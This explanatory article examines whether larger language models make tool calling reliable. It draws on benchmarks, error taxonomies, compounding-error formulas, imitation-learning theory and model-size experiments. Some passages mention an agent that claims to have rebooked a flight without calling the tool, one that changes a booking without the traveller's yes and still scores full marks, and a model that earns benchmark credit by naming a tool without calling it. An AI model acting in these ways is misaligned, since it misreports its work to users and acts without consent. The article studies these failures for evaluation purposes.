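# Does Scaling Language Models Make Tool Use Reliable, or Does Reliability Need Its Own Training and Architecture?

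## How a tool call works and where it can fail

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot look up today's fares, change a database record or send an email. Tool use, also called function calling, lets it do these things. A developer describes some functions to the model, the model writes a request to run one of them, and ordinary software carries out the request. The term "AI agent" usually means a language model that makes such requests repeatedly during a task.

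An agent's reliability depends on the tool calls it makes. Language models are much larger than the first ones that used tools, and they make far fewer basic mistakes. But over the same period, developers also trained models on examples of tool calls, and engineers built software that blocks or repairs bad calls. Researchers disagree about which of these changes caused the improvement and whether further scaling alone would eliminate the remaining errors.

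A *tool call* is text that a model emits and that software reads as an instruction to run a named function with given arguments. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of a tool's name, arguments and argument types. The *harness* is the software that presents the tools to the model, checks and runs its calls, and returns the results.

### One call from request to result

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline help desk with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. One reservation, 4WQ150, is a business-class round trip between Dallas and Los Angeles that returns on 26 May 2024. Suppose the traveller asks to come back a day later.

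Before the model sees that request, the harness puts the tool schemas into its prompt. A simplified schema for the tool `update_reservation_flights` would list four required arguments: a reservation number, a cabin class, a list of flights with dates, and a payment method. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's system inserts these definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in a syntax the model was trained on. The model therefore reads schemas as text, and they take up part of its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

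The model would normally start with tools that only read, to fetch the reservation and search for flights. The airline's policy also obliges it to list the change and get an explicit yes from the traveller. Then it emits the call, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
update_reservation_flights(
  reservation_id = "4WQ150",
  cabin          = "business",
  flights        = [HAT170 on 2024-05-22, HAT022 on 2024-05-27],
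  payment_id     = "gift_card_3576581"
)
```

Nothing has happened to the booking yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes the mechanism as rather crude signalling inside the text, with special markers to show where a call begins and ends. He says the model produces these markers because its training contained many examples of the format. The harness finds the markers, parses the text between them, checks the name and arguments against the schema, and runs the function. It then adds the result to the conversation, labelled with the call's identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the traveller or makes another call.

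### Breaking the call

A *selection error* is a mistake in choosing whether to call a tool or which one to call. The model might call `cancel_reservation`, or a tool that does not exist, such as `change_return_date`. It might call nothing and tell the traveller that the return is now on the 27th. It might also call a tool unnecessarily, such as searching for flights when the traveller only asked for a date already given in the conversation.

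An *argument error* is a call to the right tool with the wrong contents. The model might leave out the payment, invent a gift card number, write the flights as a single string where the schema asks for a list, or enter the date as 28 May.

*Execution errors* happen during or after a call. The airline's database may be down. The function may run correctly and report a refund that the model then describes as a charge. The model may also lose track of the new date when it changes the baggage, or respond to the message "payment not found" by repeating the same call.

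These classes are based on where an error appears, which is sometimes not where it began. One customer in the retail half of τ-bench wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, had the shop's inventory in its context but exchanged the lamp for one of the same brightness. Yao and colleagues reasonably class this as a wrong argument, but the error began when the model misread the result of an earlier call. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), describes a different scheme, for testing web interfaces, in which the interpretation of outputs is a separate class, alongside invocation, input specification and execution.

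*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 150 queries about films, patents, travel and similar subjects, and sorted the failures more finely, into seven categories. Its harness checks each call and stops four of the seven types of failure before anything runs.

| ToolScan category | Example | Class | Stopped before running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | Fetches a film's details but not the streaming services the user also asked for | Selection | No |
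| Incorrect function name | Calls a tool that is not on the list | Selection | Yes |
| Incorrect argument value | Asks for workplace jokes when the user wanted food jokes | Argument | No |
| Incorrect argument name | Writes `releasestart` for `startyear` | Argument | Yes |
| Incorrect argument type | Gives the text "True" for the logical value True | Argument | Yes |
| Repeated calls | Sends the same call over and over, even when it fails | Execution | No |
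| Invalid format | Emits text that the harness cannot parse | No readable call | Yes |

The list has no separate category for choosing an existing but unsuitable tool. When a model confuses two similar functions, such as a patent search by title and one by title and date, Kokane and colleagues count the result among the insufficient calls. Insufficient calls were the most common failure in their tests, so some of what looks like giving up early is confusion between similar functions.

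### Errors that software can detect, and silent ones

A program can use the schema alone to recognise the four categories of error that ToolScan's harness stops, without knowing what the user wanted. Constrained decoding can prevent most of these errors by blocking any token that would break the schema as the model writes.

The function's own code detects other errors. If the traveller's profile contains no such gift card, the airline's function returns an error and leaves the booking alone. Detected errors do little harm, because the error message goes back into the context and the model can try again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather request without a location, and says that Claude models will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

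If the model mistakenly writes 28 May and the flight has seats that day, the call succeeds. The date has the right format, the flight exists and the card is valid, so the function changes the booking and reports success. Every later step builds on the mistake, and only the traveller is in a position to notice it.

A call with correct values can also be a silent error. In τ-bench's airline, passengers with basic economy tickets may not change flights, but the function does not enforce this rule, and the policy document includes a warning that the agent must check for itself. The call above would run just as smoothly for a basic economy ticket, but it would be a selection error because the agent should have refused. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures of GPT-4o in the retail tasks. Wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer made up 55% of them, misjudged rules 25%, and requests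 that the agent only partly carried out 19%. Those shares describe a model from 2024 and have aged more than the pattern in the worked examples, where the decisive call always ran without an error message from the software.

### How benchmarks decide that a call is correct

The method that takes the least computation compares the call with a reference answer. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used test of this kind, parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the call into function, arguments and values. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that comparing trees is fairer than comparing strings because argument order and formatting stop mattering, while types still have to match exactly. Since no function needs to run, the method extends easily to thousands of functions.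 However, it can miss that two values mean the same thing, a weakness that *MAVEN* (2026) also points out. If the reference has "LAX" and the model writes "Los Angeles", a strict comparison marks the call wrong even if the airline's function would accept either.

Running the call avoids that problem if a working function is available. The leaderboard also uses this method, and it adds two more for longer conversations, which *LoopTool* (2025) describes. One checks the state of the simulated system after each turn, and the other compares the model's sequence of calls with the shortest list of calls that would have satisfied the user.

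τ-bench looks only at the end. It compares the final database with the one correct outcome, checks that the agent's replies contained any information the user needed, and gives a mark of 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. How the agent got there makes no difference, so it may look up as many flights as it likes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark for just this lack of ambiguity: either the flight has changed correctly or it has not. But the method demands tasks with exactly one right outcome, and writing them is laborious. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times to find unclear instructions, and even so traced 4 of 40 failures in a later sample to their own wording. They also concede that a full mark is a necessary condition for success and perhaps not a sufficient one. An agent that changes the flight without waiting for the traveller's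 yes breaks the policy and still scores 1.

The meaning of a tool-call accuracy score also depends on the unit being scored. *Per-call accuracy* is the share of single calls with both the right tool and the right arguments. Under a stricter measure, which *Agent-Reflex* (2026) takes from the benchmark ACEBench, a conversation turn counts as correct only if every call in it is correct. *Agent-Reflex* also notes that a model can score near the maximum on the leaderboard's curated single calls and still fail its multi-turn tasks.

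### One success in k attempts, or k successes

Suppose an agent completes the flight change in 80% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Over three attempts,

- pass@3, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%;
- pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 0.8³ = 51.2%.

Both numbers describe the same agent. Pass@k suits work like programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt and the failed ones only use computing time. An airline cannot change a booking three times and keep the best version. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for such cases, and researchers still report it, for example in *CAST* (2026).

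Nobody knows the true success rate of a task, so pass^k has to be estimated from trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, that gives 56/120, or 46.7%. This is lower than 0.8³, or 51.2%, because the formula never counts the same trial twice in a selection. Averaged over many such experiments, the estimate approaches the true pass^k.

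The chance of k successes in a row depends on how failures are spread across tasks, so it can't be calculated by raising a benchmark's average score to the power k. An agent that averages 80% might solve every task four times out of five, or it might always solve four fifths of the tasks and never the others, in which case pass^3 and pass@3 are both 80%. GPT-4o's record in the retail tasks lay between these extremes. Its average was 61.2%, and if every task had been equally hard, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been about 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%. Much of the unreliability therefore came from particular tasks. This is more useful to know than the average, because an operator can keep an agent away from tasks that it usually fails.

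### Four meanings of scale

"Scale" most often means parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, and it does here unless noted otherwise. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports a typical result, in which accuracy on an early version of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 25.65% at 3 billion parameters to 57.12% at 34 billion within one family of programming models.

Training compute is the calculation used to train a model. It grows with the parameter count and the amount of text, so a small model trained for a long time can use more of it than a large one trained briefly. Inference compute is the calculation a model uses to answer. A developer can raise it by letting the model reason longer before each call, or by sampling several attempts and choosing among them, though choosing is difficult. Albayaydh and colleagues report a study of ten agents in which neither method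 reliably helped, partly because the agents could not tell which of their attempts had worked, so a high pass@k is of little use to them.

In its loosest sense, scaling means moving to a newer model generation, as when people compare this year's release with last year's. A new generation usually changes the size, the training data and the post-training together (post-training is the stage after next-word prediction, in which developers train the model on chosen examples or with rewards), and companies seldom disclose how much each changed. Comparing generations therefore cannot show whether size made a model better or worse. Ronacher found that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to the calls of a file-editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. He suspects that post-training had accustomed the newer models to a different file-editing tool.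 That is a guess about a closed system, but the case shows how a new generation can improve in general ability and still get worse at following one tool's schema.

### Positions in the dispute

People who expect larger general models to make tool use reliable attribute most bad calls to poor understanding. Choosing the right lamp or applying a baggage rule takes reading and reasoning, and both improve with general ability. A τ-bench experiment is consistent with this view. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 percentage points, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell by only 1.2, presumably because GPT-3.5 could barely use the rules even when it had them. But the two models belong to different generations, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

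A second camp holds that reliable calling needs its own training signal. Next-word prediction rewards plausible text, and an invented gift card number is plausible. Anthropic tells developers that Claude calls certain standard tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. It publishes no figures with the claim. Kokane and colleagues found that xLAM-8x7B, a model tuned for function calling, completed 72% of the ToolScan queries, against 10% for Mixtral-8x7B, a general model of the same nominal size, and 73% for GPT-4. The gap between xLAM and Mixtral probably overstates the benefit of tuning. Mixtral scored below the smaller Mistral-7B, which completed 24%. It also did about equally badly in all seven categories, and this pattern looks more like a mismatch with the test's prompt than a specific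 lack of skill. Kokane and colleagues credit both tuning and, in GPT-4's case, size.

Engineers often answer that guarantees belong in the software, because even the best model's output is probabilistic. Ronacher, once sceptical of strict schema enforcement, came to think that the harness needs stronger guarantees somewhere. OpenAI advises developers to take work away from the model wherever code can do it. If the application already has the number of the traveller's open reservation, it should fill in that number itself, so that no model, whatever its size, can get it wrong. Code can't do the same for the date, because the harness has no way to infer that the traveller meant the 27th.

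The last position is that different errors need different remedies, with software for malformed calls, perhaps larger models for misread inventories, and special training for knowing when not to act. Uneven progress supports this view. Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls, while memory, dynamic decisions and long tasks remained open problems. Albayaydh and colleagues observe that developers had aimed their fine-tuning and structured output modes most directly at single calls. They think this plausibly explains the progress there, though the models were also getting larger at the time.

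## What theory predicts about larger models and long tasks

Changing a flight takes an agent a handful of tool calls, but reconciling a month of invoices may take hundreds, and one wrong call can spoil the job. Both sides of the dispute about scaling use the same formula from elementary probability to relate per-call accuracy to success on such tasks, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

### From one call to a hundred

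Suppose each call is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. A task of n calls then succeeds with probability pⁿ, because every call must be correct. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) notes that engineers use the same rule for machines that stop when any one part breaks. An agent with p = 0.99 completes a 100-call task 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 completes it 90% of the time.

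Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the question round and ask how long a task can become before the success rate falls to some chosen level s. Setting p to the power H equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The table gives the longest task, in calls, that an agent can complete at three required success rates.

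| Per-call accuracy | Success over 20 calls | Success over 100 calls | Longest task at 50% | Longest task at 90% | Longest task at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 | 2 | none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

The comparison between rows matters most for people who expect scaling to work. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a benchmark of single calls, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. They apply the formula to a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models: the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. An agent can keep up that pace if its error rate halves with each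 doubling, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, although each gain in accuracy is half the one before. The match is loose because METR measures tasks by the time a person would need, not by the number of calls.

Sceptics point out that pⁿ falls towards zero as n grows, for any p below 1. To complete 100 calls with 99% success, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 calls, and for 1,000 calls about one in 100,000. Sinha and colleagues took their assumptions partly from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who headed a slide for a 2023 debate "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reported a modest positive correlation (0.36) between parameter count and per-step reliability across a range of open models, but found that no model was perfect on any non-trivial task. Every model would therefore fall below any fixed success rate on a long enough task.

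Much of this disagreement is about s, the required success rate. Raising it from 50% to 99% divides the horizon by 69 whatever the value of p, and restoring the original horizon takes about six halvings of the error rate. A 50% horizon is a fair measure of progress for a programmer who can discard a bad attempt, but it is nearly useless to a firm whose agent pays suppliers. The formula does not include parameter count, so how much a larger model raises p has to be determined by experiment.

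When failures are spread unevenly across tasks, average accuracy is a poor guide here, just as it is for pass^k. If half of an agent's tasks consist of calls it always gets right and the other half of calls it gets right 98% of the time, its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes 57% of its 100-call tasks rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Dependence within a task can have the opposite effect, since experiments have found that errors become more frequent after earlier errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, because the formula shows which quantities matter but is poor at forecasting a particular agent's success rate.

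### Catching errors and trying again

An agent can survive many of its mistakes, because the harness or the function often rejects a bad call and the model can send another. Let e be the chance that an attempt at a call is wrong, and d the share of wrong attempts that some check catches. An attempt is correct with probability 1 − e, wrong and caught with probability ed, and wrong but unnoticed with probability e(1 − d). If every caught error leads to a fresh attempt with the same odds, the agent moves on only after a correct call or an unnoticed error. The chance that it moves on with an error is

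e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

With e = 0.05 and d = 0.9, this is 0.005/0.955, or about 0.5%. Success over 20 calls rises from 36% to 90%, and the agent makes only about 5% more calls. To get the same result without checks, a developer would need a model with roughly a tenth of the error rate.

Checks help most when they come after each call. If the agent can only repeat the whole task, its success rate is pass@k, and three attempts at the 20-call task would raise that from 36% to only 74%, even with a perfect check at the end. Some actions can't be retried, and Siraj and Barbati give the example of an airline booking. They calculate that if a task must succeed 90% of the time without retries, a model with 95% per-step reliability can handle two steps and one with 99% can handle ten. For longer tasks, they advise changing the task's design, for instance by adding a human check before each irreversible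 step.

In the retry formula, more attempts can improve reliability only up to a limit, because they cannot remove errors that the check misses. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming problems. They sampled solutions from models of different strengths, accepted those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran a much fuller set of tests on the accepted ones. The weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The share of errors that a check catches therefore depends partly on the model, and a small model with a retry loop cannot always replace a larger one.

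Stroebl and colleagues also found that false successes became more common as the number of attempts grew. The models solved the easy problems early, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, where a wrong answer was more likely to be accepted. When a false success did four times as much harm as a true success did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

An extreme case shows how much the retry formula depends on errors being independent across attempts. Suppose again that 5% of calls go wrong on the first attempt, but that the model always gets these calls wrong, perhaps because it misreads "the day after" in the same way every time. The check still catches 90% of wrong attempts. The model then repeats the mistake on each retry until the check misses it, so the final error rate is 5%, the same as without checking. A limit of three attempts would help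 by turning about 73% of these calls into visible failures that the harness can pass to a person, but it would not increase the number of calls the model gets right.

Voting is a way to find errors without a separate check, and it depends on the same assumption. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a model for one move at a time, gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

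1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four would give 99%. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, with a lead of three, and it made every move correctly.

This is the best evidence that a long error-free run does not need a very large model. But the puzzle is unusually favourable, because every step has the same form and the experimenters supplied the strategy. Voting also works only if the right answer is likelier than any wrong one, so a consistent misreading would win the vote. The errors were not fully independent either. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Meyerson and colleagues saw many more such cases until they discarded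 overlong and badly formatted answers.

A mistake that every check misses at first may still be found later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with three states: a clean run, a run that contains an error, and a failed run. At each step, a clean run acquires an error with probability q, and a run with an error either recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an agent that never recovers lasts 53 steps on average. Halving q extends that to 87 steps, while raising r from zero to 0.5 extends it to 387. The paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. Under these values, adding recovery does help more than halving q at first, but once r is 0.5, halving q nearly doubles the run again, so a lower error rate and better recovery multiply each other's effect.

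### Learning only from correct histories

The main theoretical argument for a separate training signal is that copying correct examples does not teach an agent to recover from errors. This argument comes from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn to act by watching an expert, and is older than language models.

Faultless airline transcripts contain no examples of what to do after booking the wrong date. A model trained on them is therefore more likely to make further mistakes after its first one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step while it stays on the expert's path, and gets every remaining step wrong after its first error. In a task with T steps, a first error near the start leads to about T mistakes and one near the end leads to about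 one, so the expected total is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one error did not lead to others. The general bound is εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the expected number of mistakes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that operate websites.

The remedy is to train on the situations that the learner itself gets into, which researchers call on-policy training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger. The learner performs the task, the expert marks what it should have done at each point, and the learner trains on all the corrections so far. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where u is the most loss a single mistake can add if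 the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Two qualifications weaken the contrast between T² and T. First, the ε in the linear bound is the error rate on the learner's own path, which includes situations an expert would never get into, so the same ε is harder to achieve. Second, if a task fails at the first mistake, later mistakes make no difference, and the chance of failure is about εT under either kind of training, as the pⁿ formula implies. On-policy training therefore has an advantage only where the learner can recover from a mistake.

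Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, made a more fundamental objection. They studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective in next-word prediction, and proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs may not depend on the length of the task. They analyzed whole runs instead of single steps. In the simplest case, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Learner and expert then follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. If training makes that chance small, errors have little opportunity to spread.

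This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues took the number of demonstrations as given, and showed that longer demonstrations contain enough information to push the error rate per step down. Their result requires that

- the learner is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly;
- the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do;

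- the total reward for a task is bounded, as it is when a task simply passes or fails.

If the expert's choices vary, the learner needs more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. If penalties also add up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and on-policy training does no better in general. Foster and colleagues found special cases in which it helps. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but the correction afterwards is easy to learn.

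Model size affects whether a model meets the condition about representing the expert. Foster and colleagues trained networks to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and performance fell as the sequences grew longer, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex network. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a learner cannot represent its target, next-word prediction amplifies errors as length grows. Rohatgi and colleagues name limited capacity as one cause and training a weak model on a strong model's output as another. A larger model should reduce this problem, but they state that no other training objective of the same step-by-step type, including those of on-policy imitation, can fully avoid it.

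Imperfect demonstrations restore much of the case for on-policy training. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that the expert slips at random at each step and that the learner should match what the expert would do without slips. The number of recorded demonstrations needed for copying then grows exponentially with task length, because the share of demonstrations without a slip follows the pⁿ formula. If an expert slips on 5% of steps, about 36% of its 20-step demonstrations are clean, but only 0.6% of its 100-step demonstrations are. If the learner instead asks the same expert for advice on its own path, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the on-policy methods clearly outperformed copying when the expert was noisy. The analysis assumes that the learner sees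 no reward, so a developer who can test which recorded tool calls worked, and discard the rest, is in a better position than the theorem assumes.

So the theory supports training a model on its own mistakes when demonstrations are noisy and mistakes are reversible, as is true of much tool use. It does not establish that a large model with plenty of clean examples would need such training.

### A low error rate and a guarantee

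More capable models and better training both reduce the probability of a bad call, but neither reduces it to zero. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the usual procedure converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. Tokens that would break the schema therefore keep some probability. If their combined probability is one in a million at each position and a call is 50 tokens long, about 50 calls in every million will be malformed.

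A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, or limit it by discarding unlikely ones before sampling. Both methods rely on the model's ranking of tokens, and no one can test every context to confirm that an invalid token never ranks first.

Constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to a valid call, so a finished call must match the schema, whatever the model's size or training. This guarantee depends on the constraint software being correct, and it does not cover a call cut off by a length limit.

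A constraint also covers only structure, so a wrong date in the right format would still pass. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its calls wrong and four fifths of those are malformed. A constraint would at best raise its chance of getting 20 calls in a row right from 36% to 82%, and the remaining errors would all be silent.

Even that assumes that a call forced into the right format has the right contents, which Meyerson and colleagues give reason to doubt. In their puzzle, badly formatted answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong, and discarding those answers worked better than repairing the format. They did not test constrained decoding, but it might hide the same warning sign by making the call well-formed, so the harness would not request another.

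## Experiments on single calls across model sizes

Comparing models of different sizes from one family is the cleanest way to measure how much size raises per-call accuracy, because these models usually share an architecture and much of their training data. Researchers often choose Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it comes in many sizes.

### Failing to start a call

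In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,980 synthetic tasks that involved checking invoices against a database. Half the tasks supplied the invoice as an image, so the system first had to call a text-recognition tool. It then had to query the database and update a record. The table adds up the published error counts, which amount to one error per failed task.

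| Qwen2.5 size | Success | Failed tasks | No usable call | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 13.9% | 1,704 | 1,644 | 60 |
| 7B | 57.3% | 845 | 821 | 24 |
| 14B | 96.6% | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| 32B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72B | 95.1% | 97 | 97 | 0 |

At every model size that had failures, at least 96% of them were cases where the model never produced a call the harness could run. Huang, Malwe and Wang read 200 such failures from three small models. In about 68%, the model had omitted the call and written prose instead, for example by stating a payment amount that it should have fetched from the database. The other 32% were malformed calls, with a wrong tool name (`database_query` for `db_query_tool`), broken syntax or invented fields. For the 3B model, omissions made up about 89%. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) likewise reports that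 omitting a required tool accounted for about three quarters of Qwen2.5's selection errors at both 3B and 7B.

Argument errors are few partly because a model can only get arguments wrong in a call that it starts. If each label marks the first thing that went wrong, the 3B model reached the database update in 1,948 tasks, started it in only 311, and got the arguments wrong in 35 of those (11%). The 7B model started 1,138 updates and got the arguments wrong in 3 (0.3%). The share of started updates with argument errors therefore fell steeply with size, although the raw totals make these errors look like a minor problem at every size.

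The same counts show that the models failed at different steps. The 3B model almost always started the query and then failed at the update. The 7B model nearly always started the update if it got that far, but it often failed to call text recognition or the query tool. It also tended to loop, averaging 20.7 steps per task compared with 8.6 for the 14B model. Steady growth in a single skill would not obviously produce this pattern. Instead, each model seems to misread the instructions in its own way and repeat the error across hundreds of similar tasks, since the experimenters kept the prompts fixed and turned random sampling off.

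For the same reason, the 1,980 tasks provide much less evidence than 1,980 independent tasks would. They all come from one workflow. The Qwen models also date from 2024, and Huang, Malwe and Wang compressed them to about 4 bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual storage, to suit desktop and laptop hardware. They attribute the drop at 72B to "task-specific capacity limits", which hardly explains why a model with more than twice the capacity should do worse. All 97 of the 72B model's failures were again calls that it did not start properly.

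Special training for tool use did not help in this test. Functionary, a family of models tuned for function calling, improved with size, from 7.5% of tasks at 8B to 53.2% at 70B, but scored well below Qwen models of similar size. About 45% of the smaller Functionary model's sampled failures were malformed calls, against about 11% for the 3B Qwen model, so Functionary may have scored low partly because it had learned a different call format from the one this harness expected.

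Among the closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 44 tasks, 39 of them because of wrong arguments and none because it didn't start a call. Wrong arguments may therefore become the main problem once a model starts its calls reliably, even if they are rare overall.

### Choosing tools and filling arguments

The 7B model looks far more capable with simpler prompts and no compression to 4 bits. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B using AuditKIT, the evaluation library they present in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. They took the first 100 questions from each of five categories of the Berkeley leaderboard and counted an answer as correct only if every call in it was correct.

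| Type of question | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 98% | 98% |
| One call, with several tools to choose from | 93% | 93% |
| Several independent calls | 89% | 89% |
| Several independent calls, with several tools to choose from | 80% | 81% |
| A request that none of the tools fits | 59% | 71% |

Doubling the model's size made almost no difference on questions that required a call. The larger model was better at declining requests that its tools could not serve, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so Arora and colleagues call the difference suggestive. The test was also too small to detect some changes that matter. For example, 100 questions would probably not reveal a drop in the error rate on simple calls from 2% to 1%, which would double the length of task the model could complete.

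Qwen2.5-7B got 98% of simple calls right here but failed 43% of the invoice tasks. Huang, Malwe and Wang recommend 14B as the smallest size fit for production, but the contrast shows that this threshold depends as much on their workflow, harness and compression as on the model. In a different setting, the 7B model might be good enough, or the 14B model might be too small.

Filling arguments is harder when the user leaves some of them out. *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PTBench, a test built from 1,083 such requests. A user might ask to open an account without giving an email address, so the model has to take it from the user's profile. The model must also infer from the user's past behaviour which of several similar shopping or delivery platforms they would prefer.

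Their results separate the stages of a call:

| Share of requests | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5-7B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable output | 79% | 98% | 96% |
| Right platform | 38% | 55% | 74% |
| Right tool name | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| Right argument names | 54% | 77% | 83% |
| All argument values right | 18% | 35% | 34% |
| Everything right | 7% | 18% | 27% |

GPT-4-turbo outperformed the untuned 7B model at every stage, and Huang, Huang and colleagues attribute the lead of such models mainly to size. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4-turbo's size, and its training also differed. GPT-4-turbo was weakest at argument values, getting 81% of individual values right when they were in the request and 68% when they were in the profile. Since a call often needs several values, few calls were entirely correct. Tuning on 7,096 examples let the 7B model overtake GPT-4-turbo, mostly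 because the tuned model chose better platforms, though it did not get more values right than GPT-4-turbo.

The study applied the same tuning to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5B to 7B. The 0.5B and 1.5B models improved only slightly, while the 3B and 7B models improved substantially. Huang, Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of tool use requires a minimum number of parameters. Four sizes are weak evidence for a general threshold, but the result suggests that a very small model may be unable to learn from examples that help a larger one.

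### Failures that an average score hides

A model can also get credit for tool use without calling any tools. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two Spanish-language cybersecurity models of the same design, with about 660 million and 1.1 billion parameters. An automatic benchmark scored their tool use almost equally, at 0.660 and 0.650. Santillana then tested both models on six examples from their own training data and accepted only well-formed calls. The smaller model produced a well-formed call in all six cases, and the larger model in none. The benchmark gave credit whenever the right tool's name appeared in the text, so the larger model could score points by naming a tool without calling it.

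The most likely cause is the training text. About 65% of the smaller model's training text was code and technical material, while the larger model had seen mostly web pages and educational prose. Early in training, the larger model assigned a 43% probability to the marker that opens a call, though it was apparently reproducing memorised examples. After another 12,000 training steps, mostly on prose, that probability was below one in a million. A later training phase with many tool examples did not restore the behaviour, but about three hours of targeted training did. The larger model then correctly handled 54% of 166 requests about unfamiliar items, compared with 43% for the smaller model.

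Santillana calls this a natural experiment, because the two models differed in several ways and each had a single original training run. But the larger model had more parameters, more total training text and more tool examples, and it still could not make a call. Size therefore does not guarantee even the basic form of a tool call if the rest of the training works against it.

Both models also called tools too readily. When a conceptual question mentioned a software vulnerability or a command, the smaller model correctly answered without calling a tool 9% of the time, and the repaired larger model did so 17% of the time. Before its repair, the larger model had scored 57% on the same questions because it almost never called a tool. A high score on these questions therefore means little unless the model can also call a tool when it should.

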